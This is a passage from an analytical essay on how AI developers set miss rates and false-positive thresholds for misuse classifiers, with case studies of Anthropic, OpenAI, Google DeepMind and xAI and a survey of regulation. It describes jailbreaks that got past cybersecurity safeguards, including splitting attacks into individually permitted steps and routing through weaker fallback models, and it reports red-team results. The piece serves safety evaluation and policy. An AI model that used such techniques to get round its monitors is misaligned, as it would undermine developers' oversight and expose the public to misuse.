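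Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If those tests are right, Fable 5 gave an attacker no uplift in these cases, and the miss did almost no harm.

The government still had some reason to worry. One reported bypass is evidence that others exist, and the institute's testers had already found a separate jailbreak that worked on questions about exploitation. Officials may not have known how far Amazon's technique would extend. The damage from a serious cyberattack may also be harder to undo than a suspension.

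But the pause also did harm by taking the model away from hundreds of millions of people, including defenders. A government that allows no bypasses requires a miss rate of zero, which a company can guarantee only by blocking everything. Anthropic therefore had the better argument about what the report showed, though the government's case was stronger on what the report left unknown. A short suspension while experts investigated would be easier to defend than a rule that any bypass justifies a suspension.

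The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers that were not blocked might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also said US government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong.

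The 99% figure measures how well the classifier blocks one known technique, not how much misuse it catches. If the misses were independent, an attacker free to retry would have up to an 18% chance of getting through in 20 tries. An attacker who knew what the classifier was trained to block would probably use a different technique.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If, as Anthropic says, the misses did no harm, the break-even rule gives no reason to accept more false alarms to prevent them. The company presumably accepted them because it wanted the controls lifted. In practice, a government's response to a miss can hurt a company even when the miss itself is harmless.

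### Grading a miss after the event

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for doing so, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more severe than the one below it.

The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. This is uplift, and it counts for most when the output would speed up even experts.
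- **Breadth** is how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It scores highest if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work.

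Adding the scores makes sense if they behave like logarithms. The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly its uplift multiplied by the number of things it works on and the number of people who could use it, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. A product is also zero if any of its factors is zero. Anthropic applies this to capability gain, so a score of zero there makes the whole finding CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

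Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the bypass Amazon reported would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the other models were sound.

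Judging jailbreaks by uplift is right in principle, but it creates an awkward incentive. Once one company releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models count as less severe, because attackers can use that model instead. If several companies reason this way in turn, the harm attackers can already do can rise quickly, and the total risk to the public grows even though no company has caused a severe jailbreak by its own assessment.

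The breadth axis fits cumulative harm better than catastrophic harm. A technique that works on thousands of small businesses deserves a high score, but a narrow one could be just as bad if its one target is a power grid. Anthropic partly deals with this by treating the total score as a minimum. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if a single output is dangerous enough or nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. This makes sense when underrating a jailbreak is worse than overrating it, but it also means the most important cases depend on the reviewers' judgment and not on the formula.

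A scale like this could make miss rates more informative. If each level is five times worse than the last, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as 125 at CJS-1. A company that halved its number of jailbreaks by fixing only the mild ones would then do very little to reduce the harm. But the scale can grade only jailbreaks that someone has found and reported, so it can't show how many misses remain. It also covers only cybersecurity, and a single miss in biology could do more damage.

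For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. This would limit the harm from a jailbreak that criminals use repeatedly, but it would help much less against an attacker who needs to use it only once.

### Looser rules in July and August

Opus 5 followed in July. It was better than earlier Opus models at finding vulnerabilities but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, succeeding in 52% of attempts on the Firefox test. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocked searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that most companies ship to customers.

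The distinction roughly separates defenders from attackers, because people who maintain a program normally have its source code, whereas attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favours companies that share only their binaries, because outsiders can't use the model to search those files for flaws. The source code of much important software is also public, so attackers can read it as easily as defenders can.

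Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in how well the safeguards resisted attacks. He calls this a great trade for anyone who can accept 99% instead of 100%. That seems right for most hacking, since the harm is cumulative and the extra 1% of misses would add little. For attacks on critical systems, going from no misses to a 1% miss rate could matter more than all the false alarms avoided.

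Anthropic's August 7 biology update for Fable 5 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had consulted internal and external experts on the new rules. Its only statement about misses was that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

That leaves out the most important number, the miss rate. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology requests, so it can't have missed many dangerous ones unless users disguised them as another subject. A more permissive classifier is unlikely to miss fewer undisguised dangerous requests, but it may miss very few more if it is good at telling them apart from harmless ones. If, for example, the old version missed 0.1% of dangerous requests and the new one misses 1%, both would "generally" trigger, but the new one would let through ten times as many.

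The update may well have been right, since it mostly unblocked everyday questions and still blocked dual-use research. But Anthropic's reason for the strict launch was that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and the public has no figure for how much of that protection remains. It is odd that Anthropic gave no miss rate for this update when it gave one for a less important bypass that it considered minor.

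Part of the explanation may be that the first number was easy to get. Anthropic could test its new classifier on many versions of a technique it already had. To measure misses in biology, it would need a large collection of realistic dangerous requests, including disguised ones like those a capable attacker would send. By the earlier calculations, supporting a miss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent examples with no misses. Anthropic could still have published the result of a smaller test with its margin of error.

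### A more capable model and a wider margin

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, was more capable again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its cybersecurity as getting closer to the company's higher risk tier, in which a model can run whole attacks by itself and develop new methods. Here is how the rules changed from model to model:

| Model | Firefox attempts that produced an exploit, without the added safeguards | Cybersecurity safeguards |
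|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | Lighter, with more than half of automated attacks succeeding |
| Fable 5 | 88.4% | Strictest at launch, with 5% of automated attacks succeeding |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | Like Fable 5's, but with source-code searches allowed |
| Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | Source-code searches allowed, with a wider margin |

Anthropic chose the wider margin because the model was better at hacking and the classifiers still needed work. Yet it also expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. These claims are compatible if the margin is wider than that of Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. A classifier that separates the two kinds of request better can also have a wider margin and still produce fewer false positives.

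The tests of false alarms support this. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions in real cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. It also blocked fewer legitimate searches of source code than Fable 5.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results showing that the cybersecurity safeguards still hurt Fable 5.1's performance on some harmless work. They lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to hacking. Paddo adds that in some of Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack was on the fallback model, not Fable 5.1. A false alarm can therefore move a harmless user to a model that is both less capable and easier to attack.

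Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful requests, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. The test covers prohibited requests and the high-risk dual-use requests that Anthropic blocks for the public. A saturated test is no longer useful for choosing a threshold, because it can't show whether a slightly higher one would have caught just as much. The size of the test also limits how low a miss rate the result can support, and the result is little evidence of how well the classifiers catch attackers who disguise what they want.

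Other tests used attackers who adapt:

- Anthropic's own automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end with a working exploit, but in each a weaker model supplied the critical steps.
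- 10a Labs, another testing company, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI systems, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

If the 100 harmful questions were independent, the last result supports a miss rate below about 3%. The 74 hours at Trajectory Labs equal only two or three 30-hour campaigns, too few to learn much about rare, determined attackers. Anthropic concludes that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which on its scale must be broad, easy to find and easy to use on a model with high uplift. Jailbreaks at the lower levels may still exist.

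The four sessions that ended with an exploit also show that the number of misses depends on what a company calls harmful. Anthropic's policy allowed the separate requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so the classifiers missed nothing under that policy, although four attempts succeeded if the campaign is judged as a whole. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have given similar help. If so, the uplift was small and it is fair to count no misses.

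Anthropic left the biology safeguards as they were on Fable 5, but the model had changed. In long test conversations without those safeguards, it handled requests about biological weapons worse than Mythos 5 had, although Anthropic found that its standard instructions to the model on Claude.ai and its other safeguards reduced the problem. A dangerous answer gets through only if the model gives it and the classifiers miss it. If the model answers twice as many dangerous requests and the classifiers miss the same share, twice as many dangerous answers get through. To keep the overall risk constant, Anthropic would have needed better classifiers or a lower threshold.

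### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

By the autumn, Anthropic had also extended biology fallbacks to Opus 5.5. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as again being one model under two names, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the public and wider verified-access programmes for users who qualified.

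Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with the new model would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. These capability judgments help determine how strict the misuse classifiers must be. If nobody knows in advance which result would trigger stricter rules, a series of small improvements could take a model past the point where it needs them.

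On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

This is the clearest case of Anthropic letting the quality of its monitors decide whether it releases a model. In June it had released a model with imprecise classifiers by giving them a very wide margin. It could have tried that again, but a wide margin causes false alarms that make a model less useful, and it doesn't stop the best jailbreaks. If the classifiers' main weakness is against determined attackers, a wider margin wouldn't fix it, and waiting to release the model is the better choice.

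Amodei's idea that more capable models need a higher standard is also consistent with the formula for catastrophic harm, *m* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *s*). If a new model makes a campaign ten times as likely to succeed, and the company tolerates the same number of attacks, the acceptable miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was. A monitor that was good enough for the last model can therefore be inadequate for the new one, even if its miss rate hasn't changed.

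But Amodei didn't state the standard as a number. It could be a miss rate per request or per campaign, a number of days the safeguards must withstand expert attack, or a judgment that combines several tests. It might also limit false positives, in which case Anthropic could be waiting for classifiers that wrongly flag fewer users as well as miss fewer attackers. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, much the same access to its models as its employees have, and these evaluators may be able to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough. Unless Anthropic publishes the standard, everyone else will have to infer from the next release that it has been met.

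## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers set theirs, and what do rules require?

Other developers also rely mostly on judgment instead of a fixed miss rate. OpenAI has published error rates for some of its monitors, Google DeepMind has published how it weighs misses against false alarms, and xAI has set a limit on how often its models may answer forbidden questions. European and Californian rules require developers to explain their safeguards but set no error rate.

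### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI (2025) described a monitor for biological and chemical risk when it released o3 and o4-mini that April. The monitor is a language model that reasons about a conversation and can block the answer. In about 1,000 hours of testing, red teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then checked which of these the monitor would have blocked. The monitor missed four, a miss rate of 1.3% (98.7% recall).

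If the conversations were independent, the true miss rate on similar ones is probably between 0.4% and 3.3%. But the red teamers weren't trying to get past this monitor, and it hadn't blocked anyone, so they had no reason to rephrase a request and try again. With a 1.3% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in 20 independent tries is 23%. OpenAI acknowledged that the test didn't account for people who try again after being blocked, and relied on human monitoring to deal with them. OpenAI gave no false positive rate for the monitor, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless answers it would have blocked.

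OpenAI added this monitor before its own policy required one. The policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and the more severe Critical. A model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI judged o3 to be close to High but below it. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for a user, as High. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

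OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a monitor with two levels and gives error rates for each:

| Level | What it decides | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Whether the content is about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Whether biology content gives dangerous help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. This target covers all biology content, not specifically dangerous content. As in other cascades, a false alarm at the first level does little harm, because it only sends the content to the next monitor. If 5% of traffic were about biology, the classifier would send about 6.5% of all traffic to the reasoning monitor.

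The reasoning monitor's errors matter more because it decides what to block. OpenAI tested it on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and requests near the boundary of what it allows. If the topical classifier catches dangerous biology as often as biology in general, the two together catch about 80% of these cases (96% × 83.8%). Typical misuse would be easier to catch, but a capable attacker will produce hard cases on purpose.

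About 35% of the reasoning monitor's flags in this test were wrong. Its false positive rate depends on what share of the test cases were dangerous, which OpenAI didn't publish. The monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half of all cases were dangerous, or about 15% if a quarter were.

OpenAI says it favours recall over precision, even though this sometimes blocks safe uses. That is the right priority for biology, but a monitor that misses 16% of hard cases could be tuned further towards recall. The published figures don't show how many more false alarms that would cause.

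The model's own refusals also protect against misuse. Without the monitor, ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to about 12% of challenging prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs. If the monitor independently missed a fifth of those answers, about 2.4% of the prompts would still get unsafe answers. If it tended to miss the same requests that the model failed to refuse, as Karne found for other monitors, the share could reach 12%.

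Besides these rates, OpenAI's case for releasing the model relied on its expectation that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which would leave time to detect and ban the account. It tested this by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every active red teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The miss rate per account was therefore zero, and that rate is closer to what matters for a catastrophe than the rate per message. But OpenAI didn't say how many red teamers were active, and people who send dangerous requests all day are easier to notice than someone who spreads a few over several months.

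### When evidence of low uplift relaxes the rules

OpenAI has also concluded that it was too cautious in treating GPT-5 as High in biology. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) discusses a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with access to leading models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI decided that the similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini wasn't High in biology either, but it still treats its stronger models as High.

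This fits the formula for catastrophic harm, in which lower uplift raises the tolerable miss rate. But the trial doesn't show that the uplift was zero. In its pooled estimate, novices were 1.42 times as likely to succeed with the models, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Cybersecurity before Astra

OpenAI has moved away from fallbacks in cybersecurity, while Anthropic has come to rely on them. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI's fallback was to switch suspicious users to a less capable model. When it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI replaced this fallback with blocks on individual messages that its classifiers rated as high-risk. It also set account-level thresholds that can lead to human review and then a warning, restricted access or a ban.

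OpenAI blocks high-risk messages for business customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, unless they have joined its trusted-access programme. For customers whose data it keeps, it monitors use and acts against malicious users afterwards.

This makes sense for cumulative harm, because later review can replace blocking only when there is something left to review. It would be a poor rule for catastrophic harm, which a later ban can't undo. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity, not Critical, so the choice was defensible at the time. OpenAI's account of these safeguards doesn't include a miss rate or false positive rate for the monitor.

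Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the next model, GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error. In separate tests, the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that outside red teamers had found. OpenAI had therefore fixed known attacks, but these tests did not measure how long it would take to find a new one.

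OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards mainly to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work. This approach treats hacking largely as cumulative harm. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra and catastrophic cyberattacks

That reasoning became harder to defend with the next model, Astra. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such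 targets from a general goal. In one test, Astra worked for 29 hours without expert guidance and broke through a browser's defences, then took another 12 hours to do the same to the official release.

OpenAI now plans for three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself across a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It assesses risk for whole operations and campaigns, because a user can combine steps that each look acceptable. Whole operations and campaigns are the right unit to assess, but OpenAI doesn't state how many it would accept missing.

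The monitor for Astra has more parts than the one for ChatGPT agent. In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's internal activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. A pause is only a small inconvenience to a harmless user, so these classifiers can use a much lower threshold than a monitor whose flags lead directly to a refusal. Every conversation also goes through a topical classifier, which passes relevant content to a reasoning monitor.

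OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous across all accounts, but 1 in 100 is dangerous from accounts with several earlier flags. The odds that a given suspicious request is dangerous are then about 1,000 times as high if it comes from one of those accounts, which justifies a stricter threshold for them. But a security researcher whom the monitor has wrongly flagged a few times will have more trouble getting the next request answered.

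Some of OpenAI's figures for Astra do vary with severity. On prompts held back from training, and without any monitor, the model gave these results:

| Biology prompts | Error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Unsafe answer | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual use | Unsafe answer | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign | Unnecessary refusal | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Astra gives unsafe answers to severe prompts about a fifteenth as often as to dual-use ones. A company should want this pattern, but OpenAI doesn't present these rates as targets, and severe requests may simply be easier to recognise. The improvement also came with twice as many unnecessary refusals.

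SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. The miss rate therefore fell by 16.7 percentage points and the false positive rate rose by 3.7.

If 1 biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, that exchange is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 22,000 false alarms. That is easy to believe when the miss helps someone make a biological weapon, but not when it helps with a 500-dollar fraud. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble those in SecureBio's test, which counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a miss, even though some of those answers are much riskier than others.

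Despite a 17% miss rate for biology, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the attacker down. This argument is sound for novice attackers, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a better model may give the same help in fewer answers.

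OpenAI also accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Four private testing companies found no universal jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. As at Anthropic, the final standard was therefore a judgment based on all the evidence.

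Astra has a further monitor that looks for harmful actions the user never requested. It checks the model's reasoning and actions during a task, and can pause or end the task. OpenAI set the monitor's thresholds conservatively but warns that harm can still happen before it intervenes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

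### How one layer can hide another's failure

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol is cheaper, so dangerous hacking ability is no longer limited to OpenAI's most expensive model.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested it on requests for help evading DNA screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with biology classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier models. Versions with the full safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

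The system was depending almost entirely on its classifiers for this task, but a test of the complete system would not have revealed this because it would have found no misses. Suppose the classifiers miss 2% of such requests and the model normally refuses 95% of whatever reaches it. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of requests get a dangerous answer. If the model stops refusing, the figure rises twentyfold to 2%. A small test could easily miss this change, since even then 50 requests would produce only one dangerous answer on average. Developers should therefore test each layer separately as well as the whole system.

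### Google DeepMind's ten-to-one weighting

Google DeepMind has been more open than most developers about how it trades false positives against misses. For Gemini's cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives ten times as heavily as misses, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each percentage point added to the false positive rate raises recall by at least ten points.

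How much worse the weights make a miss than a false alarm depends on how common attacks are. A miss counts as about 10,000 times as bad if 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, but only about 100 times as bad if 1 in 1,000 is. The same weights can therefore be cautious or lax, depending on an attack rate that is hard to measure.

A ten-to-one weighting may suit ordinary hacking, where most of the harm is cumulative. If a company used the same weights for a catastrophic attack that is just as common but a thousand times as harmful, it would accept far too many misses, because the best slope for that attack would be 0.01 instead of 10.

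The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Before the general release of a model that reaches one, it calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case can include a miss rate, but the framework doesn't specify one for any severity of harm.

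### A published limit, and three frameworks without one

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did choose a number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before release. Anyone can check a result against that limit, which isn't true of a promise to reduce risk sufficiently.

xAI's 5% limit is hard to justify for catastrophic harm. By the earlier calculation, a 5% chance per try becomes 64% over 20 independent tries, so the limit would give little protection without strong controls on retries. The limit also doesn't change with severity, so a model that answers 4% of queries about weapons capable of killing millions would meet it. xAI could also meet the limit by choosing easy test queries. And because the limit doesn't count wrongful refusals, a model that refused everything would pass.

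Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework in February 2025. All three describe dangerous capabilities and commit the company to reducing the risk before release, but none sets a miss rate for a misuse monitor.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's monitor, and can retrain it to stop refusing. If a share *q* of attackers use such a copy and the monitor misses a share *m* of the others, the overall miss rate is

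*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

If half of attackers run their own copy, the overall miss rate is at least 50%, however good the monitor is. Determined attackers have the most reason to run their own copy, so for catastrophic misuse the developer should assume *q* is close to 1.

A developer of open models therefore has to control the risk before release, because it can't adjust a threshold or recall the copies afterwards. In the formula *m* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *s*), *m* is about 1 for these models, so *N* × *s* has to be below the tolerance *T* without any monitoring. The developer can test whether a version retrained for harm is dangerous, leave hazardous material out of the training data, or keep the weights private. OpenAI took the first approach with its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and released the models after concluding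 that even this version did not reach High.

Monitoring is still useful for cumulative harm. Many fraudsters will use whatever service is most convenient, and a company that hosts an open model can monitor its own users. Open models also affect the thresholds of closed ones, because a miss by a closed model's monitor adds little harm once anyone can run a model that gives the same help.

### The published figures side by side

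| Developer and system | Harm area | Unit measured | Miss rate | False positive rate | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 classifiers | Chemical weapons | Automated jailbreak prompt | 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals | Block |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 after August 2026 | Biology | None published | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though fallbacks fell by 85% | Fallback |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Biology and chemistry | Unsafe conversation | 1.3% | Undisclosed | Block |
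| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (reasoning monitor) | Biology | Hard test case | 16.2% | Undisclosed, with 64.7% precision | Block, possible ban |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (SecureBio's test) | Biology | Request | 17.1% | 4.7% | Refuse or block, possible ban |
| Google DeepMind, one Gemini probe | Cyberattacks | Request or conversation | 2.4% to 42%, by type of attack | 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts | Flag, or send to a language model if unsure |
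| xAI, 2025 framework | Restricted queries | Query | Limit of 5% | No limit | Refuse |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 frameworks | Several | None | No limit | No limit | Varies |

The table can't show whose monitor is best. OpenAI's tests became harder and measured different things between 2025 and 2026, so the rise in its reported miss rate from 1.3% to 17.1% doesn't necessarily mean its monitor got worse. A company that publishes a result from a hard test looks worse than one that publishes a result from an easy test or none at all, which discourages companies from publishing the most useful results.

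None of the rows gives a miss rate for whole campaigns. OpenAI's enforcement test with red teamers comes closest, but it produced no usable rate.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories of its safety chapter must define levels of risk, explain which they consider acceptable, and show that their safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta declined.

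The code requires a safety margin, meaning an allowance for error in the company's estimate of risk. Anthropic uses the term differently. The code sets no miss rate or false positive rate. To meet the requirement, a company could define its acceptable risk with either a number or a description.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. As enacted, it requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set an error rate, but it makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a company puts a 1% limit in its framework and then ignores it, the state can take it to court, which gives companies a reason not to publish a limit.

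SB 53 also separates catastrophic harm from cumulative harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that helped with two million separate $500 frauds would contribute to $1 billion in losses but wouldn't meet that definition. Its developer could still face other laws on fraud and consumer protection.

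The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in response to a miss, without having published a standard. Without one, a developer can't know in advance which miss will lead to a suspension, and it may block harmless work to be safe.

### Should every developer meet the same number?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that most companies name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. Companies whose policies share this structure can still accept very different miss rates.

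SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, rated no company better than "weak" in 2025. It wants developers to state how much risk they tolerate and to derive their safeguards from that. For a misuse monitor, this would mean publishing something like the tolerance *T* in the formula for catastrophic harm and showing how the miss rate follows from it.

The best argument for a common standard is that developers compete. A company that accepts more misses can offer a less annoying model, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A shared limit would stop companies from gaining customers this way. It would also commit them before a release, when they don't yet know how much money a strict limit would cost them. Aviation regulators already set numerical limits by severity, and NIST plans to verify DNA screeners against common standards.

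But the same miss rate can mean different risks. Suppose two developers each miss 5% of campaigns. One model attracts ten serious campaigns a year and raises each one's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The other attracts one a year and raises its chance by 0.1 points. Missed campaigns would then lead to an expected 0.05 additional successful attacks a year for the first model and 0.00005 for the second, a thousandfold difference. A single limit for both would be too lax for the first model or needlessly strict for the second.

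A strict limit would also be difficult to verify. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is at most 5% takes about 60 independent campaigns with no misses, which is expensive but possible. For 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. A regulator that required the lower rate would probably get results from thousands of similar prompts instead of independent campaigns. Companies would also train their monitors for the official test, so a good score would gradually mean less.

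Secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing miss rates. A detailed list of what a monitor misses would help attackers, but they would learn little from a single rate that they couldn't learn by testing the monitor themselves.

A better standard would limit expected harm and let the acceptable miss rate depend on the model. An independent body could run the tests, keep them secret and change them often. It could set separate limits for biology and for attacks on infrastructure, measure whole campaigns, and publish the false positive rate next to the miss rate so that no company could pass by blocking everything. A common limit is less necessary for fraud and spam, because regulators can measure the losses and hold companies responsible afterwards.
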